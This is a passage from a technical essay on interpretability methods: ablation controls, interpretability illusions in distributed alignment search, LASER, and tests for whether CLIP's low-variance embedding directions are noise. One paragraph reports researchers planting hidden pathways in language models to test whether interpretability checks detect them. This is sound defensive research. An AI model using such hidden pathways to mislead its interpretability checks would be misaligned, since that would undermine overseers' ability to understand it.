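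Replacing the outlier tokens with a mean for each position wouldn't work, because the outliers have no fixed position. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these tokens to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations to mimic registers. To check why the deletion did harm, an experimenter could make this edit first and then repeat the deletion. If deleting the sky token no longer did any harm, its role in the computation would explain the original damage.

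### Matched controls

Each of these causes of damage calls for a different control:

| Control | What it keeps the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal size | Number of directions | Losing this many dimensions always does this much harm |
| Random directions of equal variance | Number of directions and size of the change | Any equally large change does this much harm |
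| Replacement with the mean | Average activation | The harm comes from a shift in the average |
| Subspace from an independently trained model | Method of choosing directions | Any subspace found by this method does this much harm |

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) combines three of the four in a study of small language models. Each model learned arithmetic modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, in two artificial languages with no shared symbols. The researchers wanted to know whether each model used the same directions to represent answers in both languages.

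For each language, they averaged the activations for each of the 113 answers and took the eight leading singular vectors of these averages as the columns of a matrix $B$. They then deleted one language's subspace while testing the model in the other:

$$x' = x - B_{\text{other}}B_{\text{other}}^\top\,(x - \mu_{\text{own}})$$

The directions come from the other language, but the mean $\mu_{\text{own}}$ comes from the language being tested, so a constant difference between the languages can't cause the damage. The table shows the drop in accuracy from each deletion, in percentage points, averaged over 20 models. "Middle" is the site just before the model's MLP, and "end" is the site after it.

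| Deleted subspace | Addition only, middle | Addition only, end | Addition and maximum, middle | Addition and maximum, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 95.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Other language | 92.8 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Independently trained model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 23.4 |

In the models that learned only addition, deleting eight of the 128 dimensions does no harm unless they are the right eight. In those that also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, deleting random dimensions at the end lowers the score by 23 points, so a loss of that size from deleting the targeted dimensions would not have been evidence that they matter. The actual loss is 98 points.

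The control from the independently trained model adds little to the random control here, because its answer subspace overlaps with the tested model's about as much as a random subspace does (0.216 against 0.211, where 1 means the subspaces are identical). This control would be more useful for models whose axes have a special status, or for models that started from the same weights.

The study has no control for variance. The deleted subspace holds most of the differences between answers by construction, while eight random directions out of 128 hold about 6% of the variance on average. To build a direction with a target variance $\lambda$, take two eigenvectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on either side of it. The direction $a\,u_1 + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_2$ has variance

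$$a^2\lambda_1 + (1-a^2)\lambda_2$$

With variances of 3 and 1 and a target of 1.5, $a^2$ must be 0.25. Using a different pair of eigenvectors for each tested direction keeps the controls perpendicular to one another, and choosing the pairs and signs at random lets the experimenter draw many sets of controls. The experimenter should project out the tested directions before computing the eigenvectors, so that the controls don't contain them.

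A control that removes other directions with equal variance fails if the tested subspace holds most of the variance, because the remaining directions have too little. The experimenter can then swap components along the subspace between inputs instead of deleting them, which keeps their mean and variance the same.

The design would suit a dual encoder. An experimenter could estimate a colour subspace from captions, delete it from image embeddings while keeping the average image embedding, and compare the damage with that from the controls. Even a large effect would not show whether images and captions represent red in the same way. In the models that learned only addition, the two languages shared eight dimensions, but numbers were represented differently within them, with a cosine of 0.015 between the two languages' average vectors for the same number.

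### A direction that works through an idle pathway

Swapping can also mislead, because a swap can change the answer as intended even though the model doesn't normally use the swapped direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. It happens when the swapped direction combines two others, which they call disconnected and dormant. The disconnected direction varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value for every input.

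Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The illusory direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. With $x = 1$:

| Edit | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Insert the component along $v$ from a run with $x = 5$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
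| Project out $v$ | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Set both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The second row shows the illusion, where the network outputs 5 as if $v$ stored the number. The last two rows show deletions. Projecting out $v$ makes the output 0 for every $x$, and keeping the mean along $v$ makes it the average $x$ for every input. But deleting the whole plane that contains $v$ changes nothing, so the damage from removing $v$ doesn't prove that the network needs this direction. When a deletion does damage, it is therefore worth checking that the damage remains after deleting a larger part of the same component.

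Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The model must represent whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for this information using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the component along it changes the answer as intended. They applied DAS to the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and to the running total that later layers read. The table shows the percentage of the original log-odds margin between the two names that each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

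| Swapped part | MLP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input are disconnected from its output. For the running total, "disconnected" means only disconnected from the three attention heads that matter most for this task. Removing the disconnected part weakens the MLP direction a lot but barely affects the direction in the running total. DAS also found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't store anything about names.

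In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test, the measure and the word "illusion". They point out that the test would also reject the third coordinate of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, and swapping with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

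This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect that scaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would strengthen their objection. The scaled vector moves the output all the way to 5, but so does the corresponding part of the illusory direction, because the output of this network depends on only one direction. The test fails to separate the two directions in the toy network with or without scaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the directions. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from separate components.

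Wu and colleagues also note that swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Measuring an effect as a percentage of the margin can exaggerate it, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the margin without changing the answer. But GPT-2's average margin was 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that margin lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large shift for one direction in one MLP, even if the answer rarely changes.

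They argue that the directions are real facts about distributed representations and that the label "illusion" is wrong, because variation in disconnected directions is normal. That is partly fair, but the first two rows of the table give the best evidence that the MLP direction doesn't reflect normal processing. Swapping the whole MLP removed none of the margin, while swapping one direction in it removed almost half. Copying the whole state would transfer whatever the network itself does with the repeated name at this MLP.

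Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general test. They prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. The sum is exact in the copying network, which is linear. Swapping along $(1,1,0)$ adds 4 to the output, along $(1,-1,0)$ subtracts 4, and along $(0,0,1)$ adds 4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

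Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that distributed alignment search (DAS) produces these oversized effects because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On film reviews, a direction that DAS learned just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead. Inside the network, ordinary DAS also found effects at sites where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. The effect of a whole-state swap is therefore a better baseline than zero for judging a learned direction.

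Checking whether the edited vector looks natural is a weaker safeguard. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the researchers knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. On a task with "he" and "she", these successes tended to be closer to the nearest natural activation than the other successes were, so using that distance to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.21–0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

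Their own method restricts neurons later in the network to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well (AUROC of 0.82–1.00) when individual neurons left their normal range, but was much less reliable when only their combination was unusual.

It is less certain how often unmodified models have this problem. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that normally matter. A direction chosen by optimising its effect is therefore riskier than the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest, especially if the search excludes the obvious candidates.

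### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores something by editing the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this practice for facts in language models. To find where a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location, researchers restore activations layer by layer and see where the correct answer returns. They can then edit that layer's weights so that the model answers "Rome". But such edits can work as well or better in other layers, so researchers can't use the strength of the localisation to choose which layer to edit.

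Makelov and colleagues propose an explanation based on idle pathways. The standard edit changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. They show that this often has nearly the same effect as replacing the activations $x$ with $x - (v\cdot x)\,v$, which is a projection when $v$ has length 1. When they removed the disconnected part of $v$, the operation no longer produced the new answer, and its score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore create a pathway for a fact in a layer that never stored it, even when the edit looks like the removal of something already there.

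Their evidence from swapping single facts is weaker. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may have learned only to return the second fact's answer. Wang and Veitch's edits to randomly chosen attention heads provide separate evidence that successful edits are a poor guide to location.

### Why a deletion can help

A direction can carry accurate information even when deleting it improves a score. Removing CLIP's location heads helped it on Waterbirds, although those heads represent the background correctly.

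Whether background information helps or harms a model depends on the dataset. Suppose a model classifies birds, and its evidence from the bird itself favours the correct class by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The background adds 1 if it matches the bird and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The model is then right on 97.7% of matching pictures and 50% of the others. With the background direction removed, it is right on 84.1% of both.

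| Pictures with a matching background | Accuracy with the direction | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% | 84.1% |
| 72% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 84.1% |

The direction contains the same information in every row. Deleting it lowers the score by 11 points on the first dataset and raises it by 10 on the last. The gain shows that the direction is mismatched to the task, and many "degrading dimensions" in text embeddings may be mismatched to their tasks too.

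### Small singular values

The best-known case of removal improving a language model comes from LASER, the method of *The Truth is in There* (2023). LASER breaks a weight matrix down by SVD and keeps only the terms $s_i\,a_i b_i^\top$ with the largest singular values $s_i$. Doing this to selected matrices improved question answering in three language models on five datasets. According to *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), the gains came from MLP matrices in fairly late layers, and for many datasets the best setting kept less than 20% of the terms.

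*The Truth is in There* explains the gain as denoising. Some of the deleted terms favoured common words, and others favoured wrong answers of the right type. If the answer is "Paris", for example, the full model might output "the" or "Rome" because these terms outweigh the ones that favour "Paris". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* supports part of this account, because the full model had often predicted a generic word in the cases where LASER corrects the answer.

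The removed terms contain information rather than random noise. One that favours "Rome" carries the information that the answer is a city, and one that favours "the" reflects how common that word is, which helps in predicting ordinary text, the task on which language models train. Favouring "the" does harm only on a benchmark that accepts one specific word. The gain from removing these terms also depends on a search over layers and amounts of deletion, and *The Truth is in There* does not explain why it occurs mainly in late MLP layers.

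LASER also does not show that small singular values are noise in general, because a term's contribution depends on both $s_i$ and the input's component along $b_i$. A term with $s_i = 0.1$ and a component of 50 contributes as much as one with $s_i = 5$ and a component of 1.

Random matrix theory gives another reason for doubt. If all entries of a large $m \times n$ matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ is larger than $m$, then almost all its singular values lie between

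$$\sigma(\sqrt n - \sqrt m)\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma(\sqrt n + \sqrt m)$$

MLP matrices are often four times as long in one dimension as in the other. With $n = 4m$, the limits are $\sigma\sqrt m$ and $3\sigma\sqrt m$, so the smallest singular value of a purely random matrix is about a third of the largest. Values far above or below this range are signs of something learned, because randomness alone wouldn't produce them. The terms that look most like noise are therefore in the middle of the list, and deleting from the bottom removes some of the least random ones first.

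## Criteria for calling a dimension semantic or noise

In random matrix theory, noise means independent random numbers. Researchers who call a direction in CLIP's embedding space noise usually mean something looser, and the word has at least five meanings:

- sampling error, where the direction looks as it does only because of which inputs the experimenter happened to collect
- low variance, where embeddings hardly differ along the direction
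- irrelevance to a task, such as the background when the task is to name the bird
- content that nobody can name
- content that depends on no property of the input

A direction can be noise in one sense but not in another. For example, a direction that encodes the shape of a bird's beak at a tiny amplitude has low variance but isn't noise in any other sense. Grzywaczewski and colleagues removed directions from CLIP, 164 of them in ViT-L/14, and describe them as non-semantic, irrelevant and possibly memorised. But memorised content is information about particular pictures, so it can be noise only in the sense that it is irrelevant to a task.

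Taken literally, the last meaning applies to almost nothing in CLIP. The trained encoder has no random element, so the same file always gives the same embedding, apart from rounding, and every component is some function of the pixels. A more useful version is whether the component survives changes that no viewer would notice. An experimenter can make several copies of each photograph with slightly different cropping and compression, and compute the repeatability

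$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance among copies of one photograph}}{\text{variance among all copies of all photographs}}$$

If $R$ is near 1, the component reflects a stable property of the picture, whether or not anyone can name it. If $R$ is near 0, the component differs as much between two copies of one photograph as between two different photographs, so it is reasonable to call it noise.

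### Noise for one task or one sample size

Deleting information that a task doesn't need can raise the score a lot. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) embedded the ImageNet class names, computed the principal components, and kept half as many components as the space has dimensions. They then compared images using only those components. In CLIP ViT-L/14, average retrieval precision over 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3. On a set of driving scenes, however, the same projection lowered precision by 2.3 points for matching weather and by 1.0 for matching time of day, so the deleted directions evidently carried information about both.

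IsoCLIP also improved image search by deleting directions, and Magistri and colleagues argued that this helps because the training loss has no term that compares two images. Herzog and Wang doubt this kind of explanation because their projection helped SigLIP and SigLIP2 about equally (5.6 and 5.8 points), although only SigLIP2's training compares images with images. The two models differ in other ways too, but the similar gains are easier to explain if the projection removes details unrelated to the object classes.

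*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) points out that when a model's prediction is $Wh$, where $h$ is the representation, the training loss depends only on the part of $h$ in the space spanned by the rows of $W$. The rest of $h$ may or may not contain information about the task. This describes CLIP on a benchmark with ten classes but not CLIP's training, because a batch of 32,768 varied captions can span the whole space. Every direction can then affect the loss, though only weakly if captions barely differ along it.

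Whether a direction helps can also depend on the amount of data. In *DEFTS*, Zeng (2026) classified images with CLIP ViT-L/14 by assigning each one to the nearest class average within the subspace spanned by the class texts. When the averages used all the training images, dropping the components with the last 5% of the variance lowered accuracy on 11 of 12 datasets, all but ImageNet. With only a few images per class, the same cut raised accuracy.

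Suppose two classes differ by 1 on average along some direction, and images within each class have a standard deviation of 2. The estimated difference has the wrong sign 36% of the time with one image from each class, and about 0.02% of the time with 100 from each. The direction has the same content in both cases, but it can mislead a classifier in the first and help it in the second because class averages estimated from more images have less error.

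### Choosing a cutoff from the eigenvalues

A common version of the elbow rule draws a straight line from the first point on the curve of sorted eigenvalues to the last, and picks the point furthest from it. For the eigenvalues 100, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 0.3 and 0.03, the furthest point on a linear axis is the third, so the rule keeps three directions. On a logarithmic axis, the furthest point is the sixth, so it keeps six. The rule picks a point even when the curve has no clear bend.

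A sharp drop in eigenvalues can mark a real boundary. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), where the inputs varied in two underlying quantities, the top two components of a trained network accounted for 99.57% of the variance. The eigenvalues then fell by several orders of magnitude, while those of an untrained network declined smoothly over hundreds of components. But nobody knows how many quantities photographs vary in, so we can't check a drop in CLIP's eigenvalues against a known number.

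*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) sets the cutoff by testing performance instead of using the elbow. It projects a layer's output onto the leading components and keeps the smallest share of variance at which the network's results don't differ significantly from the original results (at $p < 0.01$). The cutoff depends on the task and the number of test images, since a real loss in performance may not be statistically significant on a small test set.

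Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of data that have no structure. In one version, the experimenter shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs, which preserves its variance but destroys its correlations with the others. After many shuffles, the experimenter keeps the components whose original eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same rank.

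Two coordinates with variance 2 and covariance 1 have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1. In a large sample, shuffling brings the covariance close to zero and both eigenvalues close to 2. Parallel analysis therefore keeps the direction of the coordinates' sum and rejects the direction of their difference, even though the variance along the rejected direction is 1 and can be estimated accurately. When the coordinates have similar variances and the sample is large, the method in effect keeps every component with above-average variance. In CLIP ViT-L/14 the average is $1/768 \approx 0.0013$, about five times the cutoff of 0.00025, so parallel analysis would probably reject many more than 164 directions.

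The limits on the singular values of a random matrix come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses as a baseline for the weights of language models. For a covariance matrix, the law describes how far eigenvalues spread through sampling error alone. If $n$ inputs have $d$ independent coordinates of variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

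With 768 dimensions and 1.2 million images, about the size of ImageNet's training set, the limits are 0.95 and 1.05 times the true variance. With 1,300 images, about the size of one ImageNet class, they are 0.05 and 3.1 times. The largest eigenvalue would then be nearly 60 times the smallest, even if every direction had the same variance.

Grzywaczewski and colleagues describe their noise subspace as the lower bulk of the eigenvalues and cite the paper behind this law. But in a sample as large as theirs, noise of equal strength in every direction would give an almost flat eigenvalue curve, and theirs drops sharply. Sampling error can't produce that drop, so the true variances of these directions must differ. This doesn't show whether the directions carry information, because noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others.

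Covariance matrices for single classes have a much larger sampling error than the overall covariance matrix. If the true variances within a class were all equal, the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues would point in random directions and overlap with the overall low-variance subspace by about 0.21. The measured overlap in CLIP ViT-L/14 was above 0.9, so sampling error doesn't explain the single-class subspaces either.

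### When the smallest component holds the label

A direction with little variance can contain all the information that matters for a prediction. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982), Ian Jolliffe argued against dropping components just because their variance is low, and gave real examples in which such components were important predictors. Principal components are calculated from the inputs alone, so the method doesn't favour directions related to the label.

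Suppose two coordinates both mostly measure a photograph's brightness $s$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The colour of the bird, $y = 1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, shifts them slightly in opposite directions:

$$x_1 = s + 0.1y, \qquad x_2 = s - 0.1y$$

If half the birds are red and colour is unrelated to brightness, the principal components are

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,s, \qquad \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2} = 0.14\,y$$

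with variances of 2 and 0.02. The second component holds 1% of the variance and identifies the colour without error. A researcher who keeps the leading component, with 99% of the variance, loses the colour completely.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used variance to choose which dimensions to probe. It found that a difference-in-means probe did about as well on the first 64 principal components as on the full representations, inferred that the remaining components were unlikely to add useful signal, and restricted its other probes to the same 64. However, when two groups are equally large, their averages can differ along a direction by at most twice the standard deviation along it. A low-variance direction can therefore add only a little to a difference-in-means score, even if it separates the groups perfectly. A logistic probe can give such a direction a large weight,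 so the difference-in-means result doesn't justify restricting a logistic probe to those 64 components.

Some evidence suggests that finer distinctions in CLIP's text embeddings lie in the lower-variance principal components. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) computed principal components for 75 class names from five categories: dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. Along the first component, classes from different categories were 5.02 times as far apart as classes from the same category. For components two to five, the average ratio was 1.62. Pairs of classes from the same category that were far apart along the second component were only 22% as far apart along the first.

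LiteEmbed uses this pattern to teach CLIP rare classes from a few photographs. For an Indian sweet such as anarsa, it adjusts the text embedding so that it matches the photographs, stays close to related terms such as "dessert" along the leading components, and moves away from easily confused sweets along the remaining components. On 80 Indian foods, CLIP's accuracy was 39.1%. Matching the photographs raised it to 45.3%, staying close to related terms raised it to 52.6%, and separating confusable classes raised it to 69.1%.

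The last gain is large, but the experiment doesn't compare separation along the lower components with separation along all directions, so the gain may not come from choosing the lower components. In addition, "low-variance" in LiteEmbed means everything below the leading components of a small set of class names. Those directions may well have high variance in a million captions, so the result is a reason to be cautious about variance as a criterion, but it isn't evidence about the 164 directions.

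Zeng's results support the same warning for images. The subspace spanned by the class texts consistently gave higher accuracy than the same number of leading principal components of the image embeddings. This comparison somewhat favours the text subspace, because the class texts specify which distinctions matter. It still shows that the directions in which images vary most aren't the best ones for telling classes apart.

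A direction can also have low variance because the concept it represents is rare. Whitened CLIP gives low likelihood to inputs with large values along low-variance directions. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this likelihood distinguishes captions about common concepts from captions about rare ones with an AUROC of 0.78. With a model that uses many clusters instead of a single average, the AUROC fell to 0.58, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Much of the content that Whitened CLIP rates as unlikely is therefore ordinary but uncommon, as with the Marvel films.

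### Stability across data and training runs

If a subspace barely changes when an experimenter recomputes it from another half of the data, it isn't a sampling artefact. It might still be a by-product of small singular values in the encoder's last matrix, as the overlap between ImageNet classes may be. Let $f$ be the features before that matrix, and let the matrix map the input direction $b_i$ to the output direction $a_i$ with singular value $s_i$. Before the embedding is scaled to length 1, its variance along $a_i$ is

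$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i\cdot x) = s_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b_i\cdot f)$$

If $s_i$ is 0.05, the variance along $a_i$ is 1/400 of the variance of the features along $b_i$. The features may still vary normally along $b_i$ and carry plenty of information there. In that case, low variance in the final embedding would be a poor guide to what the language model receives in a model such as LLaVA, which takes its image features from before this matrix.

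To test this explanation, a researcher can take the 164 output directions with the smallest singular values in the last matrix of each encoder, image and text, and measure how much each set overlaps with the 164 removed directions. The overlap expected by chance is again 0.21. A high overlap would support the explanation.

Comparing separate training runs is harder, because rotating the whole embedding space leaves CLIP's scores unchanged, so two runs can encode the same properties along unrelated axes. An experimenter can instead give both models the same pictures and predict each low-variance component of one from the full embedding of the other. Accurate predictions on new pictures would mean that the component reflects something about the input that both runs learned to encode. Poor predictions would be harder to interpret, since the component could be arbitrary or reflect a real property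 that only one run learned. Grzywaczewski and colleagues compared classes and different models, but not separate training runs of the same model.

### Names need a baseline

Many methods name a direction by listing the descriptions or images with the largest components along it, but even a random direction produces such a list. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any one description has a standard deviation of about 0.036. The largest of 3,498 independent cosines (the number of descriptions TextSpan uses) is typically about 0.13, and the largest of 1.3 million is about 0.18. A larger vocabulary therefore produces a closer best match by chance alone.

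The top five will often share a theme, too. If "a red bird" comes first by chance, "a scarlet bird" will also rank high because the two have similar embeddings. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random combinations of units in image networks looked as meaningful as those for single units. Heap and colleagues also got similar interpretability scores for the features of trained language models and of models with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025).

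A fair test would mix the tested directions with random ones and hide from the raters which is which. Some raters would look at each direction's top images and name the direction. Others would use the name to predict which new images have large components along that direction. If raters predict no better with the names of the tested directions than with those of the random ones, the tested directions' names are of little use.

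Being unable to name a direction is also weak evidence that it is noise. This applies to the parts of CLIP's singular vectors that SITH's concepts didn't explain. Grzywaczewski and colleagues looked at the top images for the subspace of 164 directions as a whole. They didn't show the top images for 164 random directions, so we don't know whether placeholders would also appear there.

### Sensitivity of the predictions

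Variance measures how far embeddings move along a direction, whereas Fisher information measures how much such a movement changes the model's predictions. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, use it to choose directions. If the model gives output $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x)$, the Fisher matrix is

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g_y g_y^\top, \qquad g_y = \nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)$$

where $g_y$ is the direction in which the log-probability of $y$ rises fastest. A small step $\delta$ changes the predicted probabilities by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta$, measured as KL divergence, which is zero if they stay the same.

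For each original picture, Tanvir and Zhong collected 10 variants with the same content and 64 with altered content. They averaged the Fisher matrices over part of each group, which gave $F_{\text{same}}$ and $F_{\text{changed}}$, and looked for directions $v$ with a high ratio

$$\frac{v^\top F_{\text{changed}}\,v}{v^\top\left(F_{\text{same}}+\epsilon I\right)v}$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio is high if the predictions are more sensitive to $v$ around the altered pictures than around the unaltered ones. That isn't the same as saying that the content changes along $v$, so the tests on new variants matter more than the ratio.

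In those tests, the researchers replaced a picture's components along 16 chosen directions with those of a variant, then compared the effect of altered variants with that of unaltered ones. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the ratio between the two effects was about 1.6 times as high for the Fisher directions as for directions chosen from the covariance of the movements between pictures. The two methods also chose very different directions. On a scale from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for perpendicular ones, the distance between their subspaces was 0.992, roughly the same as the distance of about 0.99 expected between two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space.

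The Fisher directions were only slightly more stable than the covariance directions when re-estimated from different variants. For CLIP, the distance between estimates was 3.30 for the Fisher directions and 3.45 for the covariance directions, where perpendicular subspaces would average 6.5. The strongest evidence that the Fisher directions matter comes from ViT-B/16, which is an image classifier, not a VLM. Inserting 16 components from an altered picture changed its predictions by 0.571 on average, while inserting all the other components changed them by 0.187.

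For CLIP, the result depends on which captions the experimenter uses. With a score multiplier of 100, and ignoring the final rescaling, the sensitivity along $v$ works out as

$$v^\top F v = 100^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v\cdot t_y)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance across the caption embeddings $t_y$, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If two captions differ by 0.04 along $v$, the sensitivity is 4 when CLIP gives each a probability of 50%, but only 0.3 when it gives one of them 98%. So a confident prediction makes a direction look unimportant. If the captions hardly differ along $v$, the sensitivity is low however much the images differ. Because texts vary little along the 164 directions, this method would almost certainly find low sensitivity there with any ordinary set of captions. That would restate the zero-shot result and say little about the images.

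### Training a probe on the removed part

The decisive test for information in the removed subspace is to discard everything else. A researcher keeps only the 164 components of each image and trains a probe on them:

1. Choose the properties in advance. Some should be ones that a viewer would call content, such as the object's class, its colour or the weather, and others should be technical, such as the level of compression.
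2. Subtract the average image embedding, compute the components along the 164 directions, and divide each by its standard deviation in the training images.
3. Train a linear probe and a small neural network, then test both on new images, with no near-duplicates of the training images among them.
4. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, and again with 164 random directions.

The rescaling matters because most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. A component with a standard deviation of 0.016 needs a weight 63 times as large as one with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same effect, which makes the usual squared penalty about 4,000 times as large. Without rescaling, a probe may give almost no weight to a direction that separates the classes perfectly. In the example with brightness and colour, rescaling changes the second component from $\pm0.14$ to $\pm1$.

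Testing a probe on new images is essential because a linear probe with 164 inputs can fit any labels for 165 images, provided the images are in general position. Repeating the test with shuffled labels shows how high a score can be by chance. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated yes/no properties on 1,000 images each, the best score will be about 54% even if every probe is guessing.

If the probe identifies ImageNet classes far better than the shuffled controls do, the subspace contains semantic information, even though deleting the subspace barely affects zero-shot accuracy. The result wouldn't show that CLIP uses this information. If the probe failed on every property tested, that would support the noise interpretation, although the subspace could still encode an untested property.

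An earlier paper, *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019), rebuilt word embeddings from only the top, middle or bottom 100 principal components and tested each version on sentence classification. Grzywaczewski and colleagues did not train a probe on the subspace they removed from CLIP's embeddings, and there seems to be no published result of this kind for CLIP's lowest-variance directions. Ahnouch and Elaachak came closest by testing the length of a much larger low-variance part of the embedding, but that single number carries little information about what a picture shows.

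### Turning edited embeddings back into pictures

Another way to look for content in a direction is to delete it and generate a picture from the result. UnCLIP generates images from CLIP image embeddings. Yu and colleagues fitted clusters to whitened CLIP embeddings, found one associated with cats, and subtracted the component along its centre while keeping the vector's length fixed. After they reversed the whitening and ran UnCLIP, the cat disappeared from the generated picture. Amplifying the component made the cat more prominent.

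This demonstration is vivid, but it is a single figure with no random direction for comparison. The generator also changes unedited pictures. When Yu and colleagues encoded and regenerated 1,000 COCO images six times in a row, the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the first and last pictures averaged only 0.59. An experimenter should therefore compare the edited picture with one generated from the unedited embedding, using the same random seed, and repeat this with matched random directions.

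Yu and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 for this experiment, so the same generator could be used to test the 164 directions. Replacing the components along these directions with their averages might change the lighting, background or grain of the picture, which would suggest what the directions encode. No visible change would be weaker evidence, because the generator may not respond to small components or may fill in plausible details. The experimenter also should not rely on CLIP to judge the pictures, since it may miss the same details.

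### A protocol for the 164 dimensions

In the table below, a false positive means calling an informative direction noise, and a false negative means calling an uninformative direction semantic.

| Criterion | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance | The content is faint or rare | Strong but meaningless variation ranks high |
| Parallel analysis | The content lies in a below-average component | Correlated artefacts pass as structure |
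| Harmless deletion | The benchmark doesn't need the content, or copies survive | The deletion does general damage |
| Stability | A real property appears in only one dataset or run | The last matrix produces the same subspace for any data |
| Nameability | The property has no name, or the vocabulary lacks it | Any direction has a plausible top five |
| Predictive sensitivity | The captions don't differ along the direction, or the model is confident | The predictions respond to an irrelevant detail |
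| Probe on the removed part | Nobody tested the right property, or the probe is too simple | Duplicates or selection among many tests inflate the score |
| Image generation | The generator ignores the component | The generator reacts to an unusual input |

The protocol starts with quick checks on the directions, then tests what information they contain, and ends by interpreting individual directions. If the probes in step 6 fail and repeatability is near zero, it is fair to call the subspace noise. If the probes succeed and deleting the subspace still doesn't hurt benchmark performance, it is more accurate to say that the subspace contains information this benchmark doesn't need.

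| Step | Status for the 164 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1. State which meaning of noise the claim uses | Partly done; the study combines several meanings |
| 2. Rule out sampling error | Largely done, through the large sample and the overlap between classes |
| 3. Recompute the subspace from other reference data | Partly done; LAION and ImageNet gave different top images |
| 4. Compare it with the encoders' last matrices and with other training runs | Not done |
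| 5. Measure repeatability across near-identical copies | Not done |
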